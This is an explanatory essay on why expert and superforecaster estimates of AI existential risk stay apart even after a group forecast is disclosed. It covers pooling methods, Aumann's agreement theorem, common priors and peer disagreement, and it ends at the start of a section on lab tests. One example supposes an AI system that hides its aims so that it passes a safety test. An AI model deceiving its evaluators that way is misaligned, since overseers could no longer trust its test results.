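# Disclosed group forecasts and expert disagreement about AI risk

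## What is disclosed, and how convergence is measured

A group forecast combines many people's probabilities into one number, the aggregate. Disclosure is when the organisers of a survey, forecasting tournament or prediction market show forecasters this number while they can still revise their own, with or without the reasons behind it. Forecasters' estimates of the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity have hardly moved closer together after disclosure. In the best-known exercise, a 2022 tournament, specialists and generalists exchanged arguments for four months, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially shifted the other. One might expect more convergence, since each forecaster has just learned what a crowd of informed people thinks. Economic theory even gives conditions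 under which people must end up agreeing (roughly, that they start from the same prior probabilities and that everyone's estimate is common knowledge).

This matters outside the field because policy makers and the public mostly see these forecasts as single figures. Three sources from 2026 reported chances of 10% or more, but for different events. In September, after a researcher left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, the L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), quoted Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's systems with human values. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The latest round of a long-running survey of AI researchers came out the same month, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reported that the median answer was also 10%. But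 the survey question has no deadline, and it counts permanent disempowerment of humanity along with extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 specialists, who gave 18 of 24 separate risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which might mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The individual estimates behind such figures vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses from well-known researchers: Yann LeCun puts the risk at zero, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano put it near one half, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy regard catastrophe as almost certain. A 2023 project brought together 22 people from two camps, one at 25% and the other at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that project and the 2022 tournament. Its research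 director, Ezra Karger, described the project in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He also argued for stating probabilities, because participants in hearings and workshops on AI policy assume that the risk is large enough to matter, yet hardly any of them name the probability they start from. That seems right, but it is also a reason to worry about how a group's number is produced, since the midpoint between 25% and 0.1% is about 12.5%, an estimate that neither camp holds.

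### Who forecasts, and under what rules

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way, usually by questionnaire. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading venues. Other designs question the same people several times. Saeri and colleagues used one of these, the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their ratings.

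A forecasting tournament adds a score. Participants assign probabilities to a list of questions, and the organisers reward accuracy once the outcomes are known. The reward has to follow a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting their honest beliefs. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows how easily a plausible rule fails. If a meteorologist who forecasts rain with probability p is paid p when it rains and 1 − p when it stays dry, they should report 100% whenever they think rain is more likely than not. The quadratic score is proper. It penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But scoring requires an outcome, and the outcome for human extinction by 2100 won't be known in time to reward anyone. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov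 and Tetlock, 2022) concluded, partly for this reason, that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a running group forecast. Someone with private information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price. The market discloses the price continuously, so every trader sees the group forecast before giving a first answer.

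Most participants are either superforecasters or domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Domain experts take part because of their work on the subject, here mostly AI or catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the 2022 tournament as a meeting of these two groups, each with its own claim to know something about the future.

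Neither claim is secure. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, points out that skill at forecasting in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another, and extinction is very different from the elections and wars on which superforecasters built their reputations. "AI expert" is also a loose label. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them worried least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Saeri and colleagues similarly caution that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk, as their own panel did, may be more concerned than experts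 in general.

### Three ways to make one number

Suppose five people put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%. Their mean is 6.2%, and their median, the middle answer when sorted by size, is 1%. Combining the answers by the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.2%. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

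So an organiser could accurately report this group's opinion back to it as either 6.2% or 1%. A forecaster who said 1% would conclude from the first figure that the group's estimate is about six times hers, and from the second that she is at the centre of the group.

The three aggregates also respond to different people:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% | 6.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
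| One of the 0.1% answers drops to 0.001% | 6.2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The 20% answer rises to 40% | 10.2% | 1% | 1.5% |

The most worried forecaster has the most influence on the mean, which barely changes when a sceptic lowers their forecast a hundredfold. The geometric mean of odds does respond to such a change, but a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the aggregate zero. Anyone using it has to drop the zeros or replace them with a tiny number, and the choice of number affects the result.

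This also happens in real surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. In the next round of the survey, according to Portfolio, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. The median had doubled while the mean had risen by about two percentage points, so how much researchers' concern appears to have grown depends on which statistic is reported.

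Theorists have tried to settle which pooling method to use by asking what properties it should have, and Neyman's thesis discusses three. Unanimity preservation requires that if everyone gives the same probability, the pool gives it too. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people gave to that event. External Bayesianity requires that, when everyone agrees on the strength of new evidence, the result be the same whether each person updates before the organiser pools or the organiser pools first and then updates the pooled probability. No method has all three. Averaging probabilities, which theorists call linear pooling, has the first two but lacks external Bayesianity, while logarithmic pooling, the family that includes the geometric mean of odds, has it.

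The five forecasters above illustrate this failure. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, updating the mean of 6.2% gives 16.6%, while updating the five forecasts separately and then averaging them gives 14.3%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is the same in either order.

That favours the geometric mean, but it doesn't settle the choice. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a reader who knows nothing about a question and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, with no idea which to trust. If the reader gives each expert an even chance of being right, the probability is the plain average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Someone who thinks that one camp has understood AI and the other has not should average the probabilities, while the geometric mean makes more sense for someone who thinks every forecaster has a partial reading of the same evidence.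 When people say 30% and 60%, the two methods give results within a point of each other, but on AI risk the choice of method can change the group forecast more than anything the forecasters learn from each other.

Whatever the method, a single number also does not show how sure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that in a standing panel of AI specialists, uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation in forecasts.

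### Percentage points and log odds

Forecasters converge when the distance between their probabilities shrinks. That distance can be measured in percentage points or in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 9% have log odds of −6.9, −4.6 and −2.3, so in log odds the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%. The gap between two people in log odds is the logarithm of their odds ratio, and the ratio itself is usually easier to read.

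Whether two camps have converged can depend on the scale used. If they start at 10% and 1%, talk, and finish at 8% and 0.5%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 7.5, but the odds ratio grows from 11 to about 17. The reverse happens if a sceptic goes from 0.1% to 1% while a worried colleague goes from 20% to 25%. The gap then widens from 19.9 points to 24, but the odds ratio falls from 250 to 33.

Which to use depends on the purpose. Percentage points are the right unit for weighing costs and benefits, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability, so a move from 10% to 8% matters more than a move from 1% to 0.5%. Log odds are better for working out what changed people's minds, because evidence that two people judge equally strong shifts both by the same amount on that scale. If alarming news tripled everyone's odds, the camps at 10% and 1% would move to 25% and 2.9%. The gap between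 them would grow from 9 to 22 percentage points, even though both read the news identically and the odds ratio stayed at 11. Reassuring news of the same strength would instead move them to 3.6% and 0.3%, which would look like convergence in percentage points.

A narrower confidence interval can look like convergence even when respondents disagree as much as before. The 2023 survey gave a narrower interval for the arrival of human-level AI than the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as agreement, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average however far apart the respondents are. On the main extinction question, the number of answers rose from 149 in 2022 to 1,321 in 2023, while the standard deviation went from 22.1 to 23 percentage points.

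Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, made on a five-point scale, as reaching consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell on it. They set no such threshold for the probabilities of harm, and experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

### What else could have moved them

If forecasters' estimates are closer together after they see the aggregate, the cause may be the aggregate itself, the arguments that came with it, news that reached everyone in the meantime, or the departure of people with unusual views.

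Between rounds of the Delphi study, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings and the written rationales, so anyone who changed a rating could have been following the crowd or could have been persuaded. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, long enough that developments in AI could also have changed ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To save participants work, the organisers filled in their earlier answers in advance, which encouraged them to leave those answers unchanged. None of this counts against the study as a way to rank risks, which was its aim, but it would make the study a poor test of the effects of disclosure.

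Dropout alone can make a group appear to converge. If the forecaster at 20% drops out of the group of five above, the mean falls from 6.2% to 2.8% and the range halves, even though nobody has changed their mind.

To separate these influences, a study would randomly assign people to see only the number, the number with reasons, or nothing, and then have everyone answer again on the same day. News should affect the three groups alike, so any difference between them comes from what they saw. The analysis would follow the same individuals throughout and check whether those who quit had held different views from those who stayed.

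### Agreement and accuracy

Even a clear finding that disclosure brought forecasts closer together would not show whether they had moved closer to the truth. The quadratic score makes this hard to judge because, for any group, the average penalty of the individuals equals the penalty of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If the five forecasters all adopt their mean of 6.2%, the variance disappears and their average penalty drops by about 0.006, whether or not the catastrophe happens. An organiser could then report that disclosure had made the participants more accurate on average, even though the group forecast was still 6.2%.

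Agreement is useful evidence when people reached their views separately, and publishing an aggregate makes those views less independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered in a survey. He does not treat the models' answers as independent judgments, because they probably reflect training data that includes expert polls. If a reader checks the researchers' figure against a chatbot's, the chatbot's answer may well come from the same poll.

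## When theory says the disagreement must end

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities and reason correctly cannot knowingly disagree about how likely an event is. They don't have to exchange evidence, as long as each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. For AI risk, this would mean that a specialist at 25% and a generalist at 0.1% could not hear each other's estimates, consider each other rational, and keep their own estimates unchanged. Forecasters have more or less done that, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions does not hold for them.

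A person's prior is their probability for a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their probability afterwards. People have a common prior if they would hold the same probabilities given the same information. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that under these conditions another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

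### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and a catastrophe happens in states 1 and 4. Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is state 4. Each person's information divides the states into cells, and Aumann calls this division a partition. Each person knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states within that cell.

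If the true state is 1, Alice knows that it is 1 or 2 and puts the probability of catastrophe at 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and puts the probability at 1/3. Each also knows the other's number, and therefore knows that they disagree. Bob would say 1/3 in both states that Alice considers possible, and Alice would say 1/2 in every state.

This is consistent with the theorem because the numbers are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 3. In state 3, Alice would think it might be 4, and in state 4 Bob would be certain of catastrophe. Bob therefore doesn't know that Alice knows his number.

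To find what is common knowledge, we start with the true state and add every state that Alice or Bob considers possible. We then add every state that either of them would consider possible if one of those states were the true one, and repeat this until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the resulting set, S. In the example, S contains all four states.

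If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is q, then she has probability q in every one of her cells inside S. Those cells fill S without overlapping, so the probability of catastrophe given S is an average of numbers that all equal q, and is also q. If Bob's probability r is also common knowledge, the same reasoning makes the probability given S equal to r. Alice and Bob share a prior, so they have the same probability given S, and q equals r.

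In the example, Alice's number is 1/2 in both her cells. Bob's is 1/3 in a cell with three quarters of the probability and 1 in a cell with the remaining quarter, so his average is also 1/2. But his number varies across S, so it can't be common knowledge.

The common prior matters only in the last step. If Alice and Bob had different priors, each person's average would be correct under that person's own prior, but the two averages could differ.

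Real people never have full common knowledge, but an approximate version of the theorem needs only something close to it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that if people are nearly certain of each other's estimates, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on, then those estimates must be close. The largest possible gap shrinks to zero as their certainty approaches 100%. Ziv Hellman proved a similar result in 2013 for priors that are close but not identical.

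### Taking turns

Aumann's theorem describes people whose estimates are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* how estimates can become common knowledge. Two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current probability, and each revises after hearing the other.

Alice first announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/2 in any state. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for everyone. Alice announces 1/2 again. Bob can now rule out state 3, because in that state she would have known that no catastrophe was coming and would have said 0. He is left with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2.

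The process has to end. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains that any informative announcement splits at least one cell of someone's partition. Cells never merge, because ideal reasoners forget nothing, and a finite number of states allows only a finite number of splits. Once the announcements stop splitting cells, the estimates are common knowledge and therefore equal.

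Alice changed Bob's mind by repeating herself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number n, there is an example in which two people state the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree on the last. So a forecasting exercise in which nobody moves between two rounds does not strictly violate the theory. That would be a generous reading, though, since it requires everyone to be drawing long chains of inference from the fact that nobody has moved.

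People can also agree without having learned what the others know. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once without learning anything about the other's roll. If they told each other their rolls, they would know the answer.

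Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a technical sense. If the probabilities are picked at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange of estimates has the same effect as sharing all the evidence. The review shows why by making the dice slightly unfair. Each face now has a different chance of coming up, from 16.4% to 17%, so a player who announces the probability of a match reveals their roll. But the other player has to notice a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. People who forecast extinction often round to 1%, 5% or 10%, which destroys this kind of information.

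Exchanges between ideal reasoners also look very different from ordinary arguments. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson imagines that Bob sees a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his estimate to end up at 90% on average, whereas most people would guess 10% or 15%. His evidence may take him to 85% or 95%, but if she could predict that he would end up below 90%, she would already have reason to lower her own estimate.

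Nobody can therefore predict the direction of the next disagreement. Aaronson compares this to two mathematicians arguing at a blackboard who, five minutes later, are still arguing but have swapped sides. If two camps move towards each other by a point or two per round, they are bargaining. That may be sensible, but it is not the process the theorem describes.

### When forecasters see only an aggregate

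Organisers of surveys and tournaments usually publish an aggregate instead of having participants announce their numbers to each other in turn. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page extended Aumann's theorem to this case in a 1986 article, which first circulated as *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (1983). They proved that if people with a common prior have common knowledge of a suitable statistic of their posteriors, all the posteriors must be equal. If partitions are finite, repeatedly announcing the statistic and letting everyone revise makes the posteriors equal after a finite number of rounds. McKelvey and Page had the Delphi method and market prices in mind, and they later tested the process in the laboratory in *Public and Private Information* (1990).

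A suitable statistic, as McKelvey and Page required, is an invertible function of a stochastically monotone one. *Characterizing stochastically monotone functions by multiattribute utility theory* (Wakker, 1992) gives the exact definition. Take two joint probability distributions over the forecasts of n people. Suppose each person's forecast under the first distribution stochastically dominates their forecast under the second, meaning that it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold, and that for at least one person it is strictly more likely to exceed some threshold. A function f is stochastically monotone if its expected value is then always higher under the first distribution, whatever the correlations between people's forecasts, provided both expectations exist and are finite.

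There is a much simpler way to check this. Brandenburger and Bergin (1990), in *A Simple Characterization of Stochastically Monotone Functions*, proved that the condition is equivalent to writing f as a sum,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where every fᵢ is strictly increasing. The mean passes, with each fᵢ equal to xᵢ/n. So does the mean of the log odds, as long as nobody answers exactly 0% or 100%, and with it the geometric mean of odds, which is an invertible function of the mean log odds.

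*Common Knowledge of an Aggregate of Expectations* (Brandenburger, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 1990) simplifies the original proof, using the fact that the aggregate is a sum. Suppose the value of the sum is common knowledge, so that it is constant across S. Its covariance with whether the catastrophe happens is then zero. Each forecaster contributes fᵢ(xᵢ) to the sum. Because xᵢ is that forecaster's correct probability given what they know, the covariance of fᵢ(xᵢ) with the catastrophe equals its covariance with xᵢ. This covariance can't be negative, because fᵢ is increasing, and it is zero only if xᵢ doesn't vary. The n covariances add up to zero, so each one must be zero. Every forecaster's probability is therefore constant across S, and Aumann's averaging argument shows that these probabilities are all equal.

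Common knowledge of an aggregate does not always make forecasts equal, even if the aggregate is strictly monotone, meaning it rises whenever any one forecast rises. Bergin (1998), in *Common Knowledge With Monotone Statistics*, notes that McKelvey and Page already had a counterexample. Without the additive form, one person's forecast can rise and another's fall without changing the aggregate, so an observer can't tell that anything changed. Bergin shows that strict monotonicity does suffice under extra assumptions, for instance when people's partitions are independent random draws. Common knowledge of the aggregate then implies, with probability 1, that each forecaster's estimate is constant, and the estimates are equal because they are all of the same event.

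The median can stay the same when one forecast rises. Suppose there are two equally likely states, one with a catastrophe and one without. One forecaster knows which state holds, and two know nothing. The forecasts are 100%, 50% and 50% in the first state and 0%, 50% and 50% in the second, so the median is 50% in both. However often an organiser announced it, the two uninformed forecasters would stay at 50%, even if everyone were perfectly rational. The mean is 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second, so they would learn which state holds from a single announcement of the mean.

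A histogram of all the answers would work as well as the mean here, because everyone could see the one forecaster at the extreme. Participants in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks saw histograms, which gave them more information than a median alone. Medians are popular because one extreme answer can't move them, but for the same reason a forecaster can't learn from a median that one person knows something the others don't.

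### Five forecasters with the same prior

The three-person example is extreme because one forecaster knows the answer. In a more ordinary case, five forecasters share a prior of 10%, and each receives one independent signal that is either alarming or reassuring. The chance that a signal is alarming is 75% if the catastrophe is coming and 25% if it isn't. Four forecasters get an alarming signal and one gets a reassuring one.

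A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Four forecasters see an alarming signal, which triples the odds to 1 to 3, so they say 25%. The fifth sees a reassuring signal, which cuts the odds to 1 to 27, and says 3.6%.

Suppose the organiser now publishes the mean log odds of −1.54, a probability of 17.7%. Each forecaster knows that all five began at log odds of −2.20 and received independent signals. Multiplying the mean by five gives −7.69, but this total counts the shared prior five times. Each forecaster therefore subtracts four priors, which leaves 1.10, a probability of 75%. Updating the prior directly gives the same answer. Four signals triple the odds and one divides them by three, so the combined factor is 27, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 1.

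All five forecasters end at 75%, three times the highest starting forecast. A forecaster with an alarming signal who treated 17.7% as the group's opinion and moved towards it would have moved in the wrong direction. The published number is useful to ideal forecasters because they can infer the evidence from it.

The median does worse even here. The organiser announces 25%, and everyone learns that at least three of the five signals were alarming, but not how many. The four forecasters with alarming signals move to about 55% and the fifth to 35%. The new median is 55%, but it would have been the same with three, four or five alarming signals, so nobody learns anything from the second announcement or any later one. The gap between the forecasters has narrowed in odds, but the remaining disagreement is permanent and no forecaster reaches 75%.

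The answer of 75% also depends on the signals being independent. If the four alarmed forecasters had all read the same report, the group would have one alarming signal and one reassuring one. These cancel, so everyone should return to 10%, even though the opening forecasts are the same as when the signals are independent.

Forecasters can account for uncertain overlap in their evidence as long as they agree on how likely it is. In an example from the LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Abigail and Benjamin try to find out whether a coin favours heads or tails. Either bias is equally likely and makes the favoured side come up 90% of the time. Someone flips the coin twice and shows each of them one flip, chosen separately at random, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads and say 90% for a heads bias. The right answer is 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they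 saw different ones. Benjamin can't tell which is the case, so after hearing Abigail's 90% he moves to 94%, and Abigail follows, even though their forecasts already matched.

### The same evidence with different priors

Suppose instead that the forecasters belong to two camps, with priors of 10% and 0.1%. If everyone knows who belongs to which camp, they can still work out each other's signals, and the pooled evidence again multiplies the odds by 27. The worried camp rises to 75% and the sceptical camp to 2.6%. Both camps interpret the evidence in the same way, so the gap between their log odds remains 4.7, as it was under their priors.

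So different priors are enough to explain why two camps would never agree, even if both are perfectly rational and share everything they know. Different priors alone would not keep people from changing their estimates, though. The sceptics in this example raised theirs 26-fold. If forecasters hear each other's arguments for months and hardly change their estimates, then they heard little that was new to them, the evidence on the two sides roughly cancelled out, or they gave what they heard little weight.

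Agreement in the theorems requires five things:

1. The forecasters have a common prior, which covers how evidence arises as well as how likely the event is.
2. It is common knowledge that everyone reasons correctly from what they know.
3. They know how far their evidence overlaps, or at least agree on the probabilities of overlap.
4. They report what they believe, and everyone knows this.
5. They go through enough rounds with an aggregate that meets McKelvey and Page's condition.

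Rational forecasters need not agree, because common knowledge of rationality is only the second condition on the list. People often treat it as if it covered the others. Rational forecasters may start from any prior, and they may not know what others have read. They may also be dishonest. Someone who wants governments to act may have a good reason to report 20% while believing 10%, and Aaronson names common knowledge of honesty as a separate background assumption. Rational people can also run out of time.

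In the formal model, the common prior covers how much people's evidence overlaps. Aaronson points out that messages are useless unless each person knows the other's partition, and that the standard solution is to include everyone's state of mind in the state of the world, over which they all share a prior. He adds that many everyday explanations of disagreement disappear once people share such a prior, because they already agree on the probability of each way of reading an ambiguous sentence or weighing a piece of evidence. A common prior is therefore a much stronger assumption than two people both saying 10% when asked.

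### Can rational people start from different priors?

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris examined economists' reasons for assuming, in nearly all their models, that people start with the same probabilities. He argued that this assumption doesn't follow from rationality as economists usually define it, which governs how people revise their probabilities but not which ones they start with. Shared experience can bring people's probabilities together when the same kind of event happens many times, as with the weather or car accidents, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI.

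Hanson has defended something close to the assumption. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he asks what a person should believe about where their prior came from, given that genes, parents and teachers might have given them a different one. He represents these beliefs with a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors that people might have had. Hanson shows that if a person's prior and pre-prior are consistent, they must believe that their own prior for an event would have been different only in situations where the event's chance was different. They must also believe that variation in other people's priors is unrelated to the event's chance. Two people with different priors can't both believe this about themselves and agree about how priors arise, so people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

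This bears on AI risk because the camps already argue about where each other's beliefs came from. A sceptic can say that worried people chose to work on AI safety because they were worried, and a worried specialist can say that the sceptic's low starting point comes from a career spent forecasting elections. In Hanson's framework, each is claiming that the other's prior came from a process unconnected with the truth, and one could in principle look for evidence about that claim.

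Aaronson took the opposite view in 2005 and called the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided". He wrote that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over possible religions, and that nothing in physics or biology predicts that people would have one. If a shared prior came from shared genes, he argued, it would be hard to say why an extraterrestrial should have a different one, since before either of you knew which being you were, you would have had no reason to think differently. Against the pre-prior, he argued that calculating what you would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. He also rejected the view that any prior is as good as any other, which would let a person call almost any belief rational.

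Ten years later, Aaronson discussed Cowen and Hanson's argument at greater length. If being born as yourself is one more fact you learned, then everything that distinguishes you from another person is information, and Aumann's theorem applies again. Aaronson concludes that people should ask themselves whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone else.

Even if Hanson is right that ideal reasoners must resolve their differences over priors, two forecasters don't do so just by reading each other's numbers. They would have to exchange the reasons for their estimates of 10% and 0.1%, such as how often past warnings of catastrophe came true, or how often a more capable species displaced a less capable one. They would also have to agree on which of these comparisons is relevant.

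### When people disagree about what evidence means

More evidence would help forecasters agree if they interpreted it the same way. Classic results in statistics show that people with different priors come to agree as they observe more data, provided that they know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis and that nobody has ruled out the truth in advance. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these likelihoods can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many observations.

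The same evidence can quickly drive two people's forecasts apart. In a small example, two people both start at a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an AI company reports that its newest system passed a safety test. The first person thinks such a report is half as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, because a dangerous system would probably have failed. The second thinks it is twice as likely, because a dangerous system would be good at hiding its aims, while an honest but less capable one would sometimes fail. If both understand the reports and apply Bayes' rule correctly, then after five independent reports of this kind the first person is at 0.3% and the second at 78%.

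*Dimensionality and Disagreement* reaches a similar conclusion for agents who have different priors and face an identification problem, where different explanations fit the same observation. Their beliefs converge to the truth if such observations are rare, but if these observations are frequent, the agents may disagree forever, and their disagreement may grow as they receive more information.

This is consistent with Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes a common prior. Two people who disagree about how reports arise do not have a common prior over the full set of states, even if they both begin at 10%. This suggests that waiting for more evidence may not resolve the dispute. Before the result is in, forecasters have to say what each possible result would mean to them.

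### How much talk agreement takes

Aaronson found that lack of time to communicate doesn't explain why the theorem fails in practice, although he had expected to prove something like this. Suppose Alice and Bob want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their common prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much either of them knows.

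The argument treats their estimates as a random walk. As long as they are likely to disagree by more than ε, each announcement is likely to move the listener's estimate by about ε in an unpredictable direction. The estimates must stay between 0 and 1, and a walk with steps of size ε tends to hit one end after about 1/ε² steps. To make this exact, Aaronson tracks the expected square of each estimate, which rises by more than δε² with every message while the disagreement lasts and cannot exceed 1.

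Two people need at most 1,000 messages to agree within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, and at most 100,000 to agree within one percentage point with the same probability. These are worst cases, but Aaronson constructs situations in which taking turns uses nearly 1/ε² messages to agree within ε. In those situations, a scheme with deliberately noisy messages needs only two. For larger groups, the limit grows with the number of people and with how many intermediaries a message has to pass through.

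Percentage points are an awkward unit for measuring agreement about AI risk. Forecasters at 10% and 0.1% are within 10 points of each other, so by this standard they agree before they have talked. Bringing the second forecaster to within a factor of two of the first would require an ε of about five points, and a far smaller one if both forecasts were below 1%.

The other difficulty is the amount of thinking required between messages. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power can imitate ideal reasoners closely enough to reach agreement, but his procedure takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 0.1, that expression equals a billion. He says the procedure is not practical, though he expects others can improve it.

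The short conversations also depend on a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit for N agents who begin without one, in which agreement on a single question requires on the order of N²D + N⁷/(δε)² messages, where D is the number of possible states. The first term comes from reaching a common prior. Unlike Aaronson's limit, it grows with the number of states, and a realistic description of the next century of AI development would have an astronomical number of them. Short conversations are therefore enough mainly for people who had no deep disagreement to begin with.

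These limits cover only agreement. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that Aaronson's result leaves open when the estimate people agree on is approximately correct.

### The same dispute among philosophers

Philosophers have mostly asked the more modest question of what you should do when you learn that an epistemic peer, someone who is as well informed as you and reasons as well, has come to a different conclusion. They don't assume a common prior or infinite chains of knowledge about knowledge.

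In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends working out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Their track records are about equally good. It would be odd for either to reason that the other must have made a mistake because their answers differ. Christensen concludes that each should become much less confident and give the other's answer about as much credence as their own.

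Adam Elga defends the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match the probability you would have given, before working through the question, to being the one who was right in a disagreement of this kind. For peers, that probability is one half. Elga does not tell people to average their probabilities.

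People nonetheless tend to apply the idea to forecasts by averaging them, and the example of the five forecasters shows why that can go wrong. The five are peers in every respect, and their probabilities average 21%, but their combined evidence supports 75%. Abigail and Benjamin give the same probability, so averaging their two forecasts would change neither, yet both should still revise.

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence on some question supports a probability of 20%, and one peer reads it correctly while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the peer who read it correctly has to give half the weight to the other's mistake. Kelly argues that a person should respond to the total evidence, which includes the peer's opinion as well as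 the arguments and data that both started with. Defenders of equal weight reply that the peer who was right has no independent way to know it, since the one who was wrong feels just as sure.

The reply seems convincing for a restaurant bill, because the friends can't see each other's working and each knows that such slips are common. It is weaker when two people have spent months going through each other's arguments, because each then has, or believes they have, a good deal of evidence about where the other went wrong. Elga limits his view in a similar way. He argues that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many related questions as well, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view does not require them to meet in the middle. The camps on AI risk are probably closer to the abortion case than to the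 restaurant. People will not treat the other side as peers on extinction if they think it is wrong about how fast AI will improve, how hard AI is to control, and how much an AI system could do in the physical world.

Kelly also warns against being impressed by the number of people on each side, because numbers mean little when the opinions are not independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally accurate forecasters is roughly as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the average forecast of the 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question in 2023 would be about as reliable as that of ten independent forecasters.

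## Laboratory tests with known priors

Two forecasters may disagree about AI simply because they started from different priors. A laboratory experiment can largely rule out this explanation. Everyone sees the same urns, learns that each is equally likely to be chosen, and watches draws of coloured balls, from which anyone can calculate the probability that each urn was chosen. If people still disagree after learning each other's estimates, the cause must be how they reason or what they believe about how others reason.

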